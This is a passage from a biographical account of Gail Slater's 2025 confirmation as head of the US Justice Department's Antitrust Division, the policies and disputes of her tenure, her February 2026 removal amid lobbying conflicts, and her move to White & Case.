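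Axios reported that Slater had told senators she would keep the Google and Apple cases going, though the words it quoted were more cautious. She intended to visit the staff, get up to speed and "take it from there." In Slater's *Questions for the Record* (2025), Durbin asked her to commit to litigating the cases and seeking strong remedies, noting that Google had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration, as had Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. Slater replied that she did not know the details of the lawsuits and would read the files in good faith.

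She gave nearly the same answer to Republicans who wanted the opposite. Eric Schmitt asked for a fresh look at cases begun by "a weaponized Biden DOJ," and Thom Tillis asked whether she would withdraw any the Division should not have brought. She told Tillis she would take "appropriate measures" if she found impropriety.

Slater made firm commitments on broader matters. She told Sheldon Whitehouse that she would prioritize enforcement against Big Tech and that nobody, including Trump's ally Elon Musk, would be exempt from appropriate enforcement. She told Peter Welch that she would not order a blanket pause on investigations and cases begun under Biden, but also that she would not continue cases the Division lacked the capacity to "zealously pursue," which left her free to drop individual ones.

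### Mergers

Slater expected the Division to accept more merger settlements than it had under Biden, if the companies offered "effective and robust structural remedies" that would not take up too much of the Division's time. A structural remedy usually requires a company to sell part of its business. The alternative is a promise about future conduct, which the government may have to monitor for years.

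Tillis accused the Biden administration of using merger reviews to extract unrelated concessions, including payments to people suing the companies in other matters. Slater pledged not to use reviews that way. She also agreed that the Division should judge mergers under Section 7 of the Clayton Act and not by what Tillis called "political priorities or special interest group lobbying."

Amy Klobuchar raised the Division's new lawsuit against a merger of two networking companies, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper. She wrote that the merger would leave two firms with more than 70 percent of the US wireless networking market. Slater declined to comment on the pending case but said her top priority would be to protect consumers.

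The table shows her answers on several other subjects.

| Subject | What Slater promised | What she declined to say |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | To make it a priority | Anything about a reported investigation of the seed industry |
| Software that landlords use to set rents | To prioritize enforcement that helps renters and homeowners | Whether it harms consumers when competitors share information through a pricing algorithm |
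| The 2023 merger guidelines | To apply them in healthcare, farming and groceries | Which changes, if any, she would make |
| Career lawyers at the Division | Not to dismiss anyone for political views | Whether she would reduce their number |
| The FTC | To work closely with Ferguson | Whether the president could legally fire a commissioner without cause |

### Independence from the White House

Democrats repeatedly asked Slater what she would do if Trump tried to use the Division to target his enemies or help his friends. Durbin and Cory Booker cited the first Trump administration's lawsuit to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, which owned CNN. Durbin said Trump had pushed for the suit because he disliked CNN's coverage of him.

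Slater promised Chris Coons that she would base all reviews on the facts and the law and would "guard against any improper influences," a promise that became difficult to keep within months. She also said she had not assured Trump, Vance or anyone else in the administration that her decisions would match the president's wishes.

She would not discuss what she would do if Trump gave an improper order. When Coons asked her to answer yes or no whether she would resign, she said, "I must respectfully reject your premise," and added that she would always follow the law. She told Durbin and Booker that she did not expect Trump to make such a request.

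Booker also asked whether she expected to have the independence to run the Division. She wrote that it was "accountable to the President and works for the American people," and that its head was "not one of the president's personal lawyers." Her answer ruled out serving Trump's private interests, but it did not settle what would happen if she gave her superiors honest advice on a merger and they overruled her.

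### Conflicts of interest

Schiff asked how Slater would handle cases against Google, Meta and Amazon, which had all belonged to the Internet Association when she worked there. She said she would consult the department's ethics officials and follow the rules. In the questionnaire, she had written that she knew of no potential conflicts. She did not promise in either answer to stay out of any particular case.

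Slater's work for Roku came up less directly, when Klobuchar asked for help with a bill that she and Grassley were sponsoring against self-preferencing by dominant platforms. Slater had handled this kind of bill for Roku. She said it would be inappropriate for a nominee to endorse legislation, but offered to discuss the issues if confirmed.

### Support from opposing sides

Slater had support from groups that disagreed about how the government should treat the largest technology companies. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns for stricter regulation of these companies, urged the Senate to confirm her quickly. Its director, Sacha Haworth, said she was well placed to build on the Division's "recent success" against Big Tech monopolists.

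The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, hosts a campaign called Don't Break What Works on its website. The day before the hearing, Don't Break What Works (2025) praised Slater's commitment to "long-standing antitrust principles" and spoke of the value of low-priced and free digital services. After the Senate confirmed her, the campaign welcomed the "scalpel" remark as a sign that the Division would return to consumer-focused enforcement and rely on existing laws.

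The two sides were mostly talking about different things. The Tech Oversight Project wanted the Division to finish its lawsuits against Google and Apple. A Republican could continue that work without adopting Biden's policies, because the first Trump administration had begun investigating Big Tech. The CCIA campaign was more concerned about new legal theories and laws. It could accept a lawyer who wanted evidence before suing and was more willing to settle merger cases, even if she also took CCIA members to court.

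Slater's answers could satisfy both because she accepted the consumer welfare standard but interpreted it broadly. Under this standard, courts ask whether a company's conduct harms competition and therefore consumers. Technology companies often argue that their free services benefit consumers. Slater told Mazie Hirono that harm was not limited to higher prices. Even when a service was free, she wrote, competition could protect users' privacy, affect how a company moderated or censored their speech, and discourage "addictive or exploitative algorithms." The CCIA campaign may have liked her emphasis on consumers, but the Division could use this interpretation against companies that offer free services.

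The industry also had a practical reason to be friendly, since Slater was likely to be confirmed and would then oversee lawsuits against some of CCIA's members.

The Teamsters union also backed her, as Grassley told the Senate in *Nomination of Abigail Slater* (2025). The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2025) welcomed her confirmation and said she understood the challenges startups faced. Its members fund young companies and often profit when larger companies buy them, so they had reason to welcome an official who was open to settling merger cases.

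### The votes

The committee approved Slater 20 to 2 on February 27, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Committee Executive Business Meeting* (2025). Democrats Richard Blumenthal and Hirono voted against her, and the published results do not include their reasons. The committee approved Blanche 12 to 10 at the same meeting, with every Democrat opposed.

On March 11 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to end debate and then confirmed Slater 78 to 19. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Vote on Slater Nomination* (2025) shows that 26 Democrats supported her, including Klobuchar and Elizabeth Warren, along with the independent Angus King. Seventeen Democrats voted no, including the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer. Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Rand Paul, the only Republican to oppose her, also voted no.

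Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, explained his opposition in his office's *Murphy Statement On Confirmation Of Gail Slater To Lead Antitrust Division*. He hoped Slater would build on the "aggressive antitrust agenda" of Jonathan Kanter, who had run the Division under Biden, but warned that a president could also use antitrust law to "corruptly reward friends and punish enemies." He said he would not support her confirmation while Trump was leading the country into "a constitutional crisis."

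## Eleven months in office, removal and return to private practice, 2025 to 2026

### "America First Antitrust"

Slater gave her first formal speech as head of the Antitrust Division on April 28, 2025, at Notre Dame Law School in Indiana, as Abbott reported in *Justice Department Introduces 'America First Antitrust' Policy* (2025). The Senate had confirmed her seven weeks earlier. In *The Conservative Roots of America First Antitrust Enforcement*, she said people asked her every week how antitrust fit into the changes under way in the Republican Party. She called her answer "America First Antitrust."

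She argued that free trade agreements, mass migration and decades of weak antitrust enforcement had benefited a few global corporations at the expense of many American towns. One of her examples was South Bend, where Studebaker closed its car factory in 1963. That was almost thirty years before the post-Cold War optimism to which she traced these policies, so the example was an awkward one. She promised to stand up for "forgotten" consumers, workers and small businesses, and quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that cheap goods are "not the essence of the American dream."

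Slater based the program on three conservative principles. The first was that antitrust protects individual liberty from private power, much as the Constitution protects it from the government. She compared online platforms to the railroads that nineteenth-century farmers fought, but thought the platforms were more powerful because they also controlled the flow of news and political speech.

Her second principle was to enforce the statutes as Congress wrote them and to follow precedent, "both old and new." The old precedents include the Supreme Court's merger decisions of the 1960s, which were much more hostile to mergers than later enforcement practice. The Court has never formally overruled most of them. Slater said new economic theories had not deprived the older cases of legal force, but she kept "an open mind" about how much weight to give them.

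The third was a preference for lawsuits over regulation. When an industry becomes too concentrated, she argued, the government ends up regulating it, as it did with the banks after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2020 she had described a rivalry between economic populists and supporters of unimpeded innovation, and her program gave both groups a reason to support antitrust enforcement.

### The monopoly cases and AI

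Slater continued the large monopolization cases she had inherited.

| Case | What happened under Slater |
|---|---|
| Google search | In September 2025 the judge barred exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The Division cross-appealed. |
| Google advertising technology | A judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and held a hearing on remedies that September. |
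| Apple | In June 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit. |
| Live Nation | The case was weeks away from a jury trial when Slater left. |

At Notre Dame, Slater cited the advertising ruling as proof of what the Division's staff could do against richer opponents. The staff had tried that case in 2024, before she arrived.

Slater's fullest statement on AI was a September speech at Georgetown, *Unleashing Innovation the American Way* (2025), given two weeks after the Google judge had chosen data sharing over a sale of Chrome. She compared large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to the internal combustion engine, and said that either regulation or exclusion by dominant companies could stop people from finding good uses for them. She drew on three earlier cases, only one of which involved a breakup. A 1956 settlement required AT&T to license its patents, which helped other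 companies build businesses around the transistor. The breakup of AT&T in the 1980s opened the telephone industry to new competitors, and a settlement with Microsoft in the early 2000s limited its ability to use Windows against young companies such as Google. Slater concluded that monopolists must not "hoard all the oxygen," and that remedies might include restructuring companies or opening access to data, users and platforms. She also rejected the idea that the United States needed "national champions" to compete with China, recalling AT&T's warning that the country would lose the Cold War if the government enforced antitrust law against the company. She did not accuse any AI developer of breaking the law.

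Slater dropped a Biden-era lawsuit against a merger of corporate-travel companies because she thought the case was a poor use of taxpayers' money, according to Hoffman (2026) in *Tensions flare inside Trump antitrust world*.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

The most damaging dispute of Slater's tenure began before she took office. In January 2025, newly installed Trump officials approved a lawsuit to block Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper, a rival in networking equipment, for $14 billion. Mike Davis, a lawyer and Trump ally who had founded a conservative legal group, welcomed the suit as a sign of aggressive enforcement. He also supported Slater's appointment and posted a selfie with her after the Senate confirmed her.

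Much of the inside account comes from Bloomberg Government's *‘Good Riddance’* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than a dozen unnamed lawyers who worked in the Justice Department or dealt with its antitrust staff. HPE hired William Levi, one of two lawyers who led the Trump transition's work on the department. Levi brought in Davis and Republican strategist Arthur Schwartz. When Slater was skeptical of their arguments, Levi and Davis appealed to her superiors, who overruled her.

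The department announced a settlement on a Friday night in late June, less than two weeks before the trial. HPE could buy Juniper if it sold its Instant On line of wireless equipment and licensed some of Juniper's software to competitors. The sale of a product line was the kind of remedy Slater had told senators she would accept. But Instant On was made for small businesses, while the lawsuit concerned the networks of large organizations.

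The department's leaders then fired two of Slater's deputies, including her principal deputy, Roger Alford. In a speech that August, Alford accused the department of perverting justice and said its decisions depended on "whether the request or information comes from a MAGA friend." He is one of the few insiders to have made the accusation publicly, although he had just lost his job in the dispute.

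A judge also had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest, as the Tunney Act, an anticorruption law from the Watergate era, requires for government antitrust settlements. When Slater left office, a hearing was due to begin the following month, and lawyers expected to question Davis and others under oath.

People familiar with Davis's work told Bloomberg Government that he used the HPE settlement to attract other clients, charged up to hundreds of thousands of dollars a month, and offered to go over Slater's head. Davis denied offering to go around her and called the story "fake news."

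### Disagreements over mergers

Slater also disagreed with her superiors about policy. Her immediate boss, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, thought that blatant antitrust violations were rare and that the Division should clear mergers quickly and settle where it could, according to one unnamed person. Woodward wanted to take part in merger reviews from the beginning, which often brought him into conflict with Slater.

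The Antitrust Division and the FTC completed 16 major merger investigations in 2025, compared with 27 in the first year of Trump's first term, according to the law firm Dechert. The total includes the FTC's work, so it is a poor measure of what Slater or Woodward did.

Slater's next known defeat was over Compass's plan to buy Anywhere Real Estate, which would combine the two largest US residential brokerages. The companies had told investors to expect a months-long review and a closing in late 2026. Slater and the Division's lawyers recommended an in-depth investigation. Davis, whom the companies had hired, persuaded more senior officials to ignore the recommendation, people familiar with the review told Bloomberg Government. The deal closed on January 9, 2026.

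Slater's predecessors had also clashed with their bosses. Companies often appeal to senior Justice Department officials, but those appeals had usually come later in a review. In December 2025, early in the review of Netflix's bid for Warner Bros., Netflix's antitrust lawyer argued for the deal to Woodward's staff. William Kovacic, the former FTC chairman in whose honor Slater had co-edited a book, said such lobbying raised the question of whether antitrust analysis still mattered.

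### Live Nation and the chief of staff

In 2024 the Justice Department and a group of states had sued Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, for monopolizing ticketing and concert promotion. They wanted to make it sell Ticketmaster. As the March 2 trial approached, the company tried to settle, with help from Davis and Kellyanne Conway, a former Trump White House adviser.

Live Nation discussed a settlement with senior department officials outside the Antitrust Division, according to press reports summarized by the law firm Proskauer. The firm called this an unusually direct example of department leadership becoming involved in an active monopolization case. Mark Hamer, the deputy overseeing the case for Slater, returned to private practice the same week she left.

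There were other signs that Slater was losing authority. In December the department had approved her trip to an antitrust meeting in Paris, then called her home partway through. On February 6, 2026, she decided not to extend the assignment of her chief of staff, Sara Matar, who was on loan from the US Attorney's office in Washington. Slater announced on X that the assignment had ended, but Attorney General Pam Bondi overruled her, and Slater deleted the post. People familiar with the matter told Hoffman that Bondi had said Slater lacked the authority to let Matar go. A department spokesman said on the record only that the post was "not accurate."

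Slater had been proud to work in JD Vance's office, but he gave her little public support. He had stayed out of the department's internal disputes, according to Semafor's *US government’s antitrust chief ousted* (2026).

### The departure on February 12

The day before Slater left, a senior official in Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche's office told Semafor that talk of her departure was "fake news." On Thursday morning she was still telling people in Washington that she planned to stay. Shortly before 11 a.m. she announced on X, without giving a reason, that she was leaving "with great sadness and abiding hope."

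In her statement, Bondi thanked Slater for her service to a division that "works to protect consumers, promote affordability, and expand economic opportunity," but she did not explain the departure either.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the White House had asked Slater to resign. Its later story added that the request followed months of tension and came in a call from the White House personnel office. The White House referred questions to the Justice Department, which declined to go beyond Bondi's statement. The public statements and the anonymous accounts are compatible, since an official can resign because the White House tells her to, but they do not establish why it wanted her gone.

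One explanation is that Slater would not follow instructions. According to Proskauer, CBS reported that she had lost the confidence of the department's leaders and had allegedly disobeyed directives. The dispute over Matar gives this account some support, because Slater announced a personnel decision that Bondi then reversed. But Slater was trying to choose her own chief of staff, and there is no public evidence that she knew Bondi would object.

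Her defenders blamed lobbyists. Douglas Farrar, who had advised Lina Khan at the FTC, said companies could get mergers approved by paying "the lobbyists who are in charge of merger control." One unnamed person told Bloomberg Government that Davis had recently criticized Slater to Trump in person and that this hastened her removal. Davis would not discuss his part in it, but he wrote "Good riddance" on X that day and later added that the story of their falling-out "won't end well for Gail."

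These explanations overlap. If Slater resisted settlements that her superiors wanted, they could have seen it as disobedience even if lobbyists had persuaded them to settle. The reporting is stronger on who contacted whom and who overruled Slater than on whether political connections changed her superiors' minds or they already favored settlements, as Woodward reportedly did.

Live Nation's shares rose by as much as 5.8 percent on the news, presumably because investors thought a settlement had become more likely. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had voted to confirm Slater, said her departure "looks like corruption," and other Senate Democrats raised concerns. The Justice Department did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the allegations. Dylan Carson, a former trial attorney at the Division, called Slater a "real deal antitrust enforcer" in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust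 Chief’s Exit Shakes Up Private Litigants, States* (2026).

### The Division after Slater

Omeed Assefi, who had been acting head of the Division before Slater's confirmation, took over again. In March he oversaw a settlement with Live Nation that CBS News described as controversial. The states continued the case without the federal government and won a jury verdict. A briefing for companies by the consultancy FGS Global, *Candeub confirmation hearing sharpens the enforcement agenda, leaves the independence question open*, said Slater was removed by the administration "after resisting a settlement" it wanted. The reports from February don't support so simple an explanation, since they also described disputes over HPE, Compass and Matar.

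Two of Slater's superiors gained power after she left. Blanche, who had shared a confirmation hearing with her, became acting attorney general on April 2. The Senate confirmed him to the permanent post in August by a single vote, as Russo reported in *Senate Confirms Blanche as AG, 50–49* (2026). When Assefi left in June, as he had long planned, Woodward took direct control of the Antitrust Division without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*.

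That September, Woodward publicly defended the role of political appointees in antitrust enforcement, saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders simply to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. Slater had said at Notre Dame that she wanted "politically accountable appointees" to enforce the law, and contrasted them with "technocrats and lobbyists elsewhere." Woodward's argument helps explain why her superiors could overrule her, but it is not an answer to the complaint about lobbyists.

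On July 21, 2026, Trump nominated Adam Candeub to succeed Slater, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Chairman Carr Congratulates Adam Candeub on Nomination* (2026). Candeub was the commission's general counsel and had taught law at Michigan State University since 2004. Godoy (2026) reported in *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head* that Candeub had also written the chapter on the FTC in Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a conservative administration.

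Candeub's views resembled Slater's. At his Senate hearing on August 5, he said the consumer welfare standard covered more than prices and stood by his earlier argument that the largest technology platforms threatened political debate. He named housing, healthcare and higher education as priorities. Several Democrats questioned his independence, and Senator Cory Booker said he would vote against him, citing the Division's decision to clear Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. without conditions. FGS Global advised companies to watch whether Candeub could choose his own deputies.

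### White & Case

On September 29, 2026, Hoffman and Goswami reported in *Trump antitrust chief Gail Slater plans a comeback* that Slater had discussed returning to private practice. Their unnamed sources said she would advise companies trying to get mergers past "an unpredictable administration." The law firm White & Case said the same day that she would join its Washington office as a partner in October, according to Law360's *Gail Slater To Join White & Case After DOJ Ouster*.

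Slater had done similar work at Freshfields more than twenty years earlier. Federal law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their former department for a year after they leave, so until February 2027 she could advise clients on a merger review but usually could not contact the Division on their behalf.
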